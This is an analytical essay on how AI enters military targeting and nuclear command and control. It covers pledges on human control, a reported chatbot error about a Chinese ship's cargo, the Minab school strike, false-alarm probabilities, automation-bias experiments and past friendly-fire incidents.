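Most public evidence about China concerns its intentions. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, but China has not since fought a war in which outsiders could watch its systems at work. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI* that the way each country integrates AI into its military is "a well-kept secret". The United States looks furthest ahead partly because its officials give conference talks and its press reports on them, so a lack of Chinese user counts does not show that few people in China use military AI.

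### AI at the nuclear boundary

In June 2026 the magazine War on the Rocks asked the analysts Scharre and Depp to revisit an article they had written on the subject two years before. In the resulting piece, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they say that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. They mention continuing progress in one area, the cybersecurity of NC3, where AI would help protect the networks but would not judge whether an attack is under way.

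Daniel Boguslaw reaches a more alarming conclusion in the same month, in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. He argues that the debate about keeping a human in the loop has overlooked "left of launch" operations, which disable an enemy's missiles before they fly, through cyberattacks, sabotage or pre-emptive strikes on launchers. The name refers to a timeline, where events before the launch lie to the left. Boguslaw traces the public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, and cites American efforts to sabotage North Korean missile tests under President Obama. He believes that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict launches and pick out what to disable, and that the intelligence methods used in Iran will spread to this task.

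The 2014 memo is good evidence that the military wanted such operations but weak evidence about AI, because the passage Boguslaw quotes is a request for cheaper missile defence and does not mention AI. His larger claim rests on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, which can more easily show that the military intends to integrate AI than that it has used AI in an operation.

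The two articles are also compatible. Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities for its own nuclear operations, whereas Boguslaw mainly discusses operations against another country's missiles. An AI system that helps a conventional bomber find a nuclear missile launcher belongs on the targeting rung, yet its use could start a nuclear crisis. AI can therefore greatly affect nuclear risk even while the Pentagon gives its work on nuclear AI a lower priority.

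The most concrete public evidence for AI in NC3 concerns early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, while people interpret the results. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. The aim was to reduce false tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, has since announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other data and find connections that analysts might miss.

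Both projects could reduce the risk of a false alarm. Agahi also suggests that AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect that a sensor is malfunctioning. This rung has the middle grade because a development contract and an announced plan do not show that warning crews use the software. An operational test report, or a commander's testimony that crews have the software on their consoles, would raise the grade to documented.

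A search for "AI in NC3" can miss relevant systems because the boundary between NC3 and other military systems is blurred. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise. An AI tool on one of those networks might affect a nuclear warning without appearing in any nuclear budget.

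### Pledges, laws and votes on human control

No public evidence places AI on the top rung, and several governments have promised to keep it off. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, recalls in the ChinaTalk interview that Defense Department officials found the idea odd when he proposed an American pledge in mid-2021. A sentence containing the pledge went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because those officials had more pressing concerns. Britain and France adopted versions later that year.

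Presidents Biden and Xi followed in November 2024 with a simpler statement about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp describe this as China publicly agreeing with the United States and consider it a valuable first step. Vaddi, who worked on the issue in government, would not call it an agreement, only the same sentence in both countries' accounts of a meeting. Including China, at least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, but their wording varies.

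A 2023 US bill would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it, and instead put a milder statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. In late 2025, more than 110 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it.

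| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Which actions are critical; how far the human may rely on AI output |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning, intelligence and advice; how either side could check |
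| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a president's decision | The information on which the president decides |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that contain AI | Compliance, since the resolution is not legally binding |

The 2022 American policy extends furthest back in the decision process, because it includes the word "informing". But an officer who reads an AI-generated threat assessment and passes it on would arguably satisfy its requirement to keep a human in the loop. The US-China statement is even looser, since a leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis could claim to have made the decision personally, although no one would review the launch itself.

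These gaps are partly deliberate. McGuire says people garble the American position into "no AI in NC3". He calls this "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly benefit warning and detection. He thinks the limit applies to the decision to use the weapons. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes a similar position. Peters thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate.

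A government could therefore honour every commitment in the table while AI filtered the sensor data, summarised the intelligence on the adversary's intentions and ranked the president's options. On Blair's timetable, the president would have about seven minutes to decide and little chance to find out which parts of the briefing came from software. Britain, France or China could do the same. Vaddi says making the pledges real would require each side to understand how AI is entering the other's armed forces, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other that access.

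## Tracing whether a false output can lead to the use of force

A president who cannot tell which parts of a briefing came from software depends on other people to have caught the software's mistakes. On the misinformed-decision pathway, a false output can lead to the use of force only if it gets past all of them. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) suggest tracing such an error with an event tree, a diagram that safety engineers use for nuclear power stations. The tree starts with one fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works.

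In their example, an AI system hallucinates (produces false information that looks credible) and reports a threat that does not exist. A backup system may correct the data automatically. If it does not, an operator may catch the error by comparing the report with the original early-warning data. If that fails too, the false report is passed on and becomes the basis for recommending a strike.

The risk from the original error is the probability that every safeguard fails to catch it. If three safeguards each catch nine errors in ten and fail for unrelated reasons, one error in a thousand gets through. If all three fail for the same reason, one in ten gets through. Saltini and Pan assign no probabilities to their branches, so those probabilities would have to come from real cases and tests.

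### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026), Lillis and Cohen describe an AI error that got past several safeguards. They write that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

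Ynetnews relays CNN's account of how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii had provided on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation.

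| Check | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst compares the chatbot's answer with the evidence | The analyst accepted the answer | Failed |
| Someone reviews the report before release | Unknown | Failed or absent |
| Recipients ask what the claim rests on | Commanders treated it as ordinary intelligence | Failed |
| Officials examine the evidence before the boarding | They found the error and stopped the operation | Worked |

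The formatting probably made the third check harder. Officers trust a standard report partly because they assume a trained analyst has weighed the evidence in it. The AI produced a report that looked the same without doing that work, which is the danger Shanahan saw in office assistants.

The last check caught the error, but very late. Ynetnews does not explain what made the officials look again. The same check would probably catch the next error if a rule requires staff to go back to the evidence before every boarding, but it might not if one officer just happened to be suspicious this time. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which verification steps the report went through before it reached the boarding force. Officials told CNN that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

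This account rests entirely on unnamed sources. Four told CNN about the move to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the detail about the armed boarding party to only two of them, while Ynetnews attributes it to all four. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification". The many outlets that repeated the story all rely on CNN, so they do not corroborate it.

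The most quoted line, that the report "almost started a war", is one source's judgement. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but calls what actually happened "merely a misuse of resources".

An earlier case supports the calmer view. In 1993 American intelligence concluded, without any AI, that the Chinese freighter Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. This is a reason to lower the estimate of how close the two countries came to war in the later case, but it doesn't settle the question, because an armed boarding at sea during a regional war would have been more dangerous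 than an agreed inspection in port.

The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence staff can make this kind of mistake without AI. CNN's sources offer a little evidence that AI makes such mistakes more frequent or harder to catch. One said that the error about the ship was not an isolated case. Several veteran intelligence officials said that AI increases the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may check them less. These are impressions, and there is no count of the errors analysts made before they had chatbots.

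### The school in Minab

Unlike the ship case, in which false information reached people who could order an operation, the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, involved correct information that never reached such people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

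The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes what American staff could have known. By 2017 commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the building from the compound. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch, painted walls and playground markings. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool.

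That tool had no connection to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays Los Angeles Times reporting, explains that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without updating its entry, and planners used images about seven years old.

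No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had suffered staff cuts, reviewed the site. It also remains unclear whether anyone began target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

AI's part is much harder to establish. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays reporting by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials. People familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said the Maven system had helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. They also said some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

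There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently chose to attack the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but pointed out that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract guarantees. It is also unknown whether Maven recommended or ranked the school as a target, or whether the same staff would have caught the error with more time and older software.

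The Pentagon's own report might answer these questions. Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the midterms, although it had been almost complete for months (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times, October). A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

If the officials are right about Maven, staff relied on a check that the software was not performing, which is a subtler failure than a hallucination. The event tree therefore had one safeguard fewer than staff believed. AI could also have supplied the missing safeguard. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such functions could not have used the analyst's note unless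 someone had first connected the two databases, but they might have detected a football pitch in more recent images.

Outdated databases have misled planners without AI too. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but their databases did not show that the embassy had moved to its new site three years earlier. The error caused a severe diplomatic crisis with China, a nuclear-armed state, but did not lead to war.

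The evidence is stronger for some steps of the pathway than for others. If CNN's sources are right, it is documented that a false AI output can reach commanders and lead them to begin an operation. It is also documented that outdated intelligence can lead to a lethal strike by a force that uses AI, but AI's contribution to the Minab strike is disputed. Nobody has documented a case in which an AI system's false output passed every check and caused an attack on a nuclear-armed state. The final step, nuclear use, remains speculative.

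### What a warning of nuclear attack is worth

Officials had time to check the ship's cargo before the ship arrived. A leader who hears that missiles are on their way may have only about seven minutes to decide how far to believe the warning. That depends on the warning system's error rates and on how likely an attack was before the alarm (the prior probability).

Suppose that a system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm in 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

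chance of attack after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + ((1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)]

Suppose the prior probability of an attack in peacetime is one in ten million per day. Over ten million such days, there would be an average of one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. So when the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 0.1%, even though the system is very accurate.

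Now suppose a severe crisis in which the prior probability of attack is one in 1,000 per day. Over ten million such days, there would be 10,000 attacks. The system would detect 9,900 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a 91% chance of attack. With the same sensors and software, an officer who dismisses an alarm as a fault will almost always be right in peacetime but usually wrong in the crisis. A leader who retaliates because of the crisis alarm still has about a one in eleven chance of starting a nuclear war over a fault.

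These inputs are illustrative. The crisis prior is high, since it implies about a 3% chance of attack in a month. The false-alarm rate may be too low, particularly in a crisis, when there are more unusual exercises and missile movements that a system could mistake for an attack. With one false alarm every 100 days instead of every 10,000, the chance that a crisis alarm is real falls from 91% to 9%.

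The calculation also shows how an AI error far from any nuclear system could matter. Suppose the true chance of attack is one in a million per day, but a leader believes it is one in 1,000 because of a false intelligence assessment, produced in the same way as the report on the Chinese ship. If an alarm then sounds, the leader will put the chance of an attack at 91%, when it is really about 1%.

The traditional remedy is to add a second sensor, as in the American two-sensor check. If the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and the two fail independently, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. The table shows the chance that an attack is under way, depending on what the sensors report and how many of their false alarms share a cause.

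| What the sensors report | Peacetime prior (one in ten million) | Crisis prior (one in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| One gives an alarm, an independent one is silent | 0.001% | 9% |
| Two independent sensors give alarms | 91% | 99.999% |
| Two give alarms, and 1% of false alarms affect both | 9% | 99.9% |
| Two give alarms, and 10% of false alarms affect both | 1% | 99% |
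| Two give alarms, but every error is common to both | 0.1% | 91% |

In peacetime, an independent second sensor is useful because its agreement with the first raises the probability of a real attack from 0.1% to 91%. In a crisis, the lack of a second detection matters more, because it lowers the probability from 91% to 9%. But it is evidence against an attack only once the second sensor should have detected one, and radar would detect incoming missiles well after satellites. Requiring both sensors to agree would also mean missing about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

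Most of the peacetime gain from a second sensor disappears if even one false alarm in a hundred affects both sensors, and AI could introduce such shared errors without anyone noticing. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, an event unlike its training examples could make it misread both. Two separate models trained on the same examples might make the same mistake. An error can also spread from one system to the other, for instance if the radar software uses the satellite system's conclusion to decide which objects to examine. In all these arrangements, the officer sees two alarms but has little more evidence than one would provide, and can no longer rely on the absence of a second alarm to reveal that the first is false.

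The ship case was a small example of this problem. A single program drew the conclusion from both public information and signals intelligence. An officer who asked the same chatbot to check its report would not have gained a second source.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The best-known Cold War warning errors show how checks have worked in practice. None of them involved modern AI.

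| Date | Cause | Time | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Data simulating a large Soviet attack entered the live warning computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command | About six minutes | Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A failed computer chip put false missile counts into messages from NORAD to other command posts | A few minutes | The command posts' displays disagreed, and the sensors showed no attack |
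| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight and clouds misled a Soviet warning satellite | About five minutes until Petrov called it false, and some 23 until he was sure | Petrov doubted that an attack would involve five missiles, and ground radar did not detect any |

Both American alarms led the military to launch or ready aircraft. In 1979, fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines. Robert Gates, later the head of the CIA, recalled that one false alarm of this period woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

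During the 1979 alarm, several command posts saw the attack on their screens, but they shared the same false input, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real. Officers had to check sensors that the simulated data had not affected. In 1980 the fault was in the messages, so different command posts saw different numbers, and the mismatch revealed the error.

One can read these cases as evidence of robust safeguards. Checks caught three unrelated faults, two in American computers and one in a Soviet satellite, within minutes of each occurring, and no leader had to decide whether to retaliate. A US Senate report of October 1980 found 147 false alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way, and none led to the use of a weapon. If all 147 were fair tests of the safeguards, the chance of failure per alarm is probably below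 about 2%. The Americans also later built a separate facility so that test data would no longer run on the live system. Even Petrov may have mattered less than people believe. Russia's mission to the United Nations claimed in 2006 that neither country would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system.

Others attribute the outcome to luck and a small sample. Three successes prove little, because safeguards that failed 63% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about once in twenty tries. Most of the 147 American alarms were much less convincing than those in the table, so they were easier tests of the safeguards. The chip also failed again on 6 June 1980, so the American system produced three serious false alarms in seven months. Petrov later said that his colleagues were career soldiers trained to obey orders, and might have reported an attack.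 The record also has a selection effect, because a false alarm that ended in nuclear war might have left no historians to study it.

The evidence supports the first reading well for peacetime but poorly for a crisis. In peacetime, officers have good reason to doubt an alarm, and the calculation above shows that they are nearly always right to do so. The 1983 alarm is the best evidence about tenser conditions, because it came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. None of the three alarms came during a war between the superpowers. Blair thought it quite possible that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if Petrov had told them the attack was real.

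An AI system would have found some of these alarms harder to recognise as false than others. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several nuclear false alarms, and in 1980 the missile counts fluctuated so erratically that software could easily have flagged a fault. The 1979 data would have been harder to reject because it was designed to resemble a real attack. In 1983, the system's response would have depended largely on whether its training examples included sunlight at that unusual angle. Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because the reported attack was so small, a reason that depended on political judgement. Agahi suspects that AI systems lack this kind of context. A designer could add a rule about very small attacks, but an adversary who knew of the rule could exploit it.

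### Planted errors, source labels and near-miss reports

Past cases are little guide to how often a false AI output would go undetected today, and armed forces could find out much more by planting errors in exercises. The organisers would insert a false claim, such as a misidentified cargo, into one of the many reports a staff receives. They would then record who caught it, how long that took and how far the operation had got. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans.

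A useful exercise should compare false reports from AI with false reports from human analysts, and staffs that have hours to respond with staffs that have minutes. The organisers should also include surprising reports that are true, or a staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Participants must not know which reports are false. The exercise network must have no connection to live systems, because simulated data could set off a false alarm there, as it did in 1979.

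The organisers would need to plant a fairly large number of errors. If staffs catch all of 30 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. They would have to catch about 300 without a miss to lower that ceiling to 1%. To tell a 10% miss rate for human reports from a 20% rate for AI reports, the organisers would need around 200 errors in each kind of report. They could test brigade and headquarters staffs on that many errors over a year or two, but not the few people who would brief a president.

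Source labels would address the weakness in the ship case, where recipients could not see that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Each claim should carry its own label stating which program produced it, from which documents, and whether a person had read those documents. A general notice that "AI assisted with this report" would soon be worthless, because so many staff now use tools such as GenAI.mil that it would appear on almost every report. Exercises could test the labels by giving half the staffs labelled reports and the other half unlabelled ones. If labels work, the staffs that receive them will catch more planted errors than the others without rejecting more true reports. Automation-bias research gives some reason to fear that staffs will ignore the labels, in which case the two groups should perform about equally well.

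Civil aviation offers a model for near-miss reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. A military version would record each false AI output, the check that caught it and what forces had done by then. If analysts catch a thousand such errors at their desks for every one that gets aircraft into the air, the early checks are strong, but if they catch only ten, more incidents like the one with the ship will probably follow. The public currently knows of one case, which it learned about months later from anonymous sources.

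Analysts could put these rates into the event tree. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for example one in ten million per year, and to test each combination of AI and older systems against it. No exercise could measure a risk that small directly, so analysts would have to multiply the rates for separate checks. They would also need evidence that the checks fail independently. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify, and that states may be unable to calculate the risk with any confidence.

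Near-miss reports also omit the errors that nobody caught. When organisers plant the errors themselves, they know the total and can work out how many were missed.

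## Measuring how much human oversight remains

An armed force can measure how long a reviewer has for each decision, what the reviewer can consult besides the machine's output, whether the reviewer can refuse in practice, and what share of planted errors the reviewer catches. It would learn more from these measures than from the usual test of oversight, which is whether a human is in the loop. The response to the Chinese ship would pass that test, because people read the chatbot's report, passed it on and sent aircraft.

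| Measure | How to measure it | How it can look sound and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Log when a reviewer opens and closes each proposal, and report the busiest hours separately | A good daily average hides a few rushed hours |
| Independent information | Sample past decisions and count how often the reviewer opened a source that the software had not used | Several screens show data from the same source |
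| Authority to refuse | Count refusals, and how often a superior overturned them | The rules let anyone refuse, but nobody does |
| Planted errors caught | Insert known errors in exercises and count the ones reviewers find | The errors are too obvious, or reviewers know a test is under way |

Reviewers need time, information and authority to review well, but these don't guarantee that they will catch errors. A staff with half an hour per target and excellent sources could still miss errors because nobody is paying attention. The catch rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers find, measures the result directly, but errors should be planted only in exercises. During a war, a force can take review times and refusals from its computer logs, so it needs both kinds of figure.

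Authority is the hardest of the four to measure. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers approve whatever it proposes. The organisers of an exercise can distinguish between these by planting a false target, having a senior officer press for quick approval, and seeing whether the reviewer still refuses. It would also help to know what happened to people who refused real proposals, because a reviewer who has seen a colleague lose a posting for slowing things down has less authority in practice than under the rules.

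### Twenty reviewers and a thousand targets

Suppose a headquarters keeps twenty review seats filled around the clock, which takes about 90 people allowing for shifts and leave. The seats provide 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes of review a day. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and one person reviews each, reviewers have an average of 28.8 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, they have just under six minutes.

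Suppose also that 1% of the proposals are wrong. The last row of the table uses 1,000 proposals an hour, the capacity an official has claimed for Maven.

| Proposals per day | Minutes for each | Wrong proposals | Missed if reviewers catch 80% | Missed if reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 24,000 | 1.2 | 240 | 48 | 120 |

Reviewers with six minutes will probably catch fewer errors than reviewers with 29. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 50% as the load grows fivefold, from 1,000 targets to 5,000, missed errors rise more than twelvefold, from two to 25.

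Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an upgrade halves the number of wrong proposals per 1,000, from ten to five. If reviewers relax as a result and catch 50% of the errors instead of 80%, an average of 2.5 get through, up from two.

Averages can also mislead when proposals arrive unevenly. If half of the 1,000 proposals arrive within four hours, reviewers have less than ten minutes for each during that time. Requiring two people to review every target would cut the daily average to 14.4 minutes per review. The rule might still be worthwhile, because two people who each independently catch 60% of errors catch 84% between them. But much of that gain disappears if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the target.

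All these rates are illustrative, and a staff without AI could make more or fewer mistakes than the software. If human analysts proposed 100 targets a day and got 5% of them wrong, they would make five errors before review, against ten for the software. The software's error rate would be a fifth of theirs, but it would still make twice as many mistakes. The total matters more for escalation than the rate, because a single strike on the wrong country could be enough to cause it.

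### Review times in Gaza and Iran

The best-known report of rushed review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, the software that Israel used to pick out suspected militants. The officers said that a reviewer might spend about twenty seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though the military knew that roughly one identification in ten was wrong. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

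Kahn and colleagues also dispute the claim. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they think the first accounts of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders required before allowing a strike.

The two accounts imply different failures. An officer who spent twenty seconds on each name could approve 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. If a tenth were wrong, 144 of those people would not be militants. If Kahn and colleagues are right, measuring review time would not reveal the problem, because an officer could spend half an hour confirming that a target met the commanders' standard when that standard was too low. The Israeli military could settle how long reviews took by publishing its logs, but it has not done so.

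Strike counts for the war with Iran are public, but review times are not. Twenty review seats would have allowed about 29 minutes for each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day, and 84 minutes at the 38-day average of about 340 a day. Nobody outside the military knows how many reviewers there were, and strike counts leave out the proposals that officers rejected, so the real review times may have been less comfortable than these figures suggest. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This describes how fast information travelled, and the time saved could in principle have gone to more careful review.

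Some of the review may have taken place long before the war, since Pentagon officials say specialists drew up target lists without AI. Early review would not guarantee good oversight. The staff who reviewed the file on the school in Minab had years to correct it but lacked independent information.

### How often people follow a machine's mistakes

Experiments can measure aspects of human oversight that war reporting cannot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants did five practice rounds of an aircraft-identification test, then ten that counted. West Point cadets later took a different version of the test.

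People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make reviewers worse by giving them confidence in the software without teaching them where it fails.

The West Point study gives the clearest numbers on wrong advice. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the civilian comparison group. Both percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The 95% confidence interval for the cadets is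 wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%.

The 8.3% does not imply a catch rate of about 92%, because the figure covers only people who changed their minds and leaves out anyone whose first answer already matched the wrong advice. The comparison group also seems to have found the task very hard. Its members averaged 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy, while the cadets averaged 77%. People who are guessing have some reason to follow advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. But the difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

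The study also leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software did not alert them. Participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. If staff relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, as officials said, they made this kind of error.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the figure would mean that the cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes everyone who kept a first answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own judgement.

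There is much less evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend repeating it with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. They also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use and oversee it. These surveys measure attitudes, and an officer who expresses caution may still approve a long queue of targets too quickly.

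### When players trusted people more

An exercise on nuclear command produced the opposite result, with players trusting human sources more than machine ones and tending to discount what the AI told them. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) ran this tabletop game for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research organisation, and describe it in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*. Players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. In successive rounds, AI merged streams of data, supported decisions, came under attack and helped with targeting.

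The game did not measure the size of this gap. AI researchers took part alongside policy specialists and asked pointed questions about testing and corrupted data. Wehsener and colleagues think that decision-makers with little technical knowledge would probably have behaved very differently. The report also appeared only three months after the release of ChatGPT, before many officials used such tools daily.

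Some players gave a good reason for their caution, which was that leaders have learned how far to doubt human intelligence but not when to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people probably overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. Distrust also can't replace oversight, because a leader who discounts every machine warning will discount the correct ones too.

The game and the aircraft test are compatible because the test gave people seconds to make a routine judgement with nothing at stake, while the game gave advisers time to argue about nuclear war. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. If so, an analyst may accept a false output that a president would have doubted. The president's caution helps only if the output still shows that it came from a machine, and the report on the Chinese ship no longer did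 when it reached commanders.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In air defence, people have had to judge a machine's output within minutes. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three crew members. The system had classified each aircraft as an incoming missile.

A British board of inquiry examined the Tornado case. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft had met the system's criteria for a missile that homes in on radars, and it did not answer the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about the wider airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the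 crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned in training to trust the software. This approach made sense for the mass missile attacks its designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low misclassification rate would mean that most of the targets identified as missiles were friendly aircraft, for the same reason that most nuclear alarms in peacetime are false.

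Automation and training were mostly to blame. The original error came from the software, and the crew had learned to accept its classifications. Commanders contributed by deploying the battery without the equipment it needed to check with others. The crew had full formal authority to hold fire, but almost no time and no independent information to justify doing so.

### USS Gettysburg in December 2024

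On the night of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. One jet was lost, though both crew members ejected safely. About a minute later, the second missile passed within one or two plane lengths of another jet.

The ship had several ways to tell friend from foe, but most were working badly that night. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the data link that shares aircraft positions kept dropping out, and by one account the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had faults. The sailors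 on duty did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. An inspector who only counted the sources on paper would have overestimated how much independent information the crew had.

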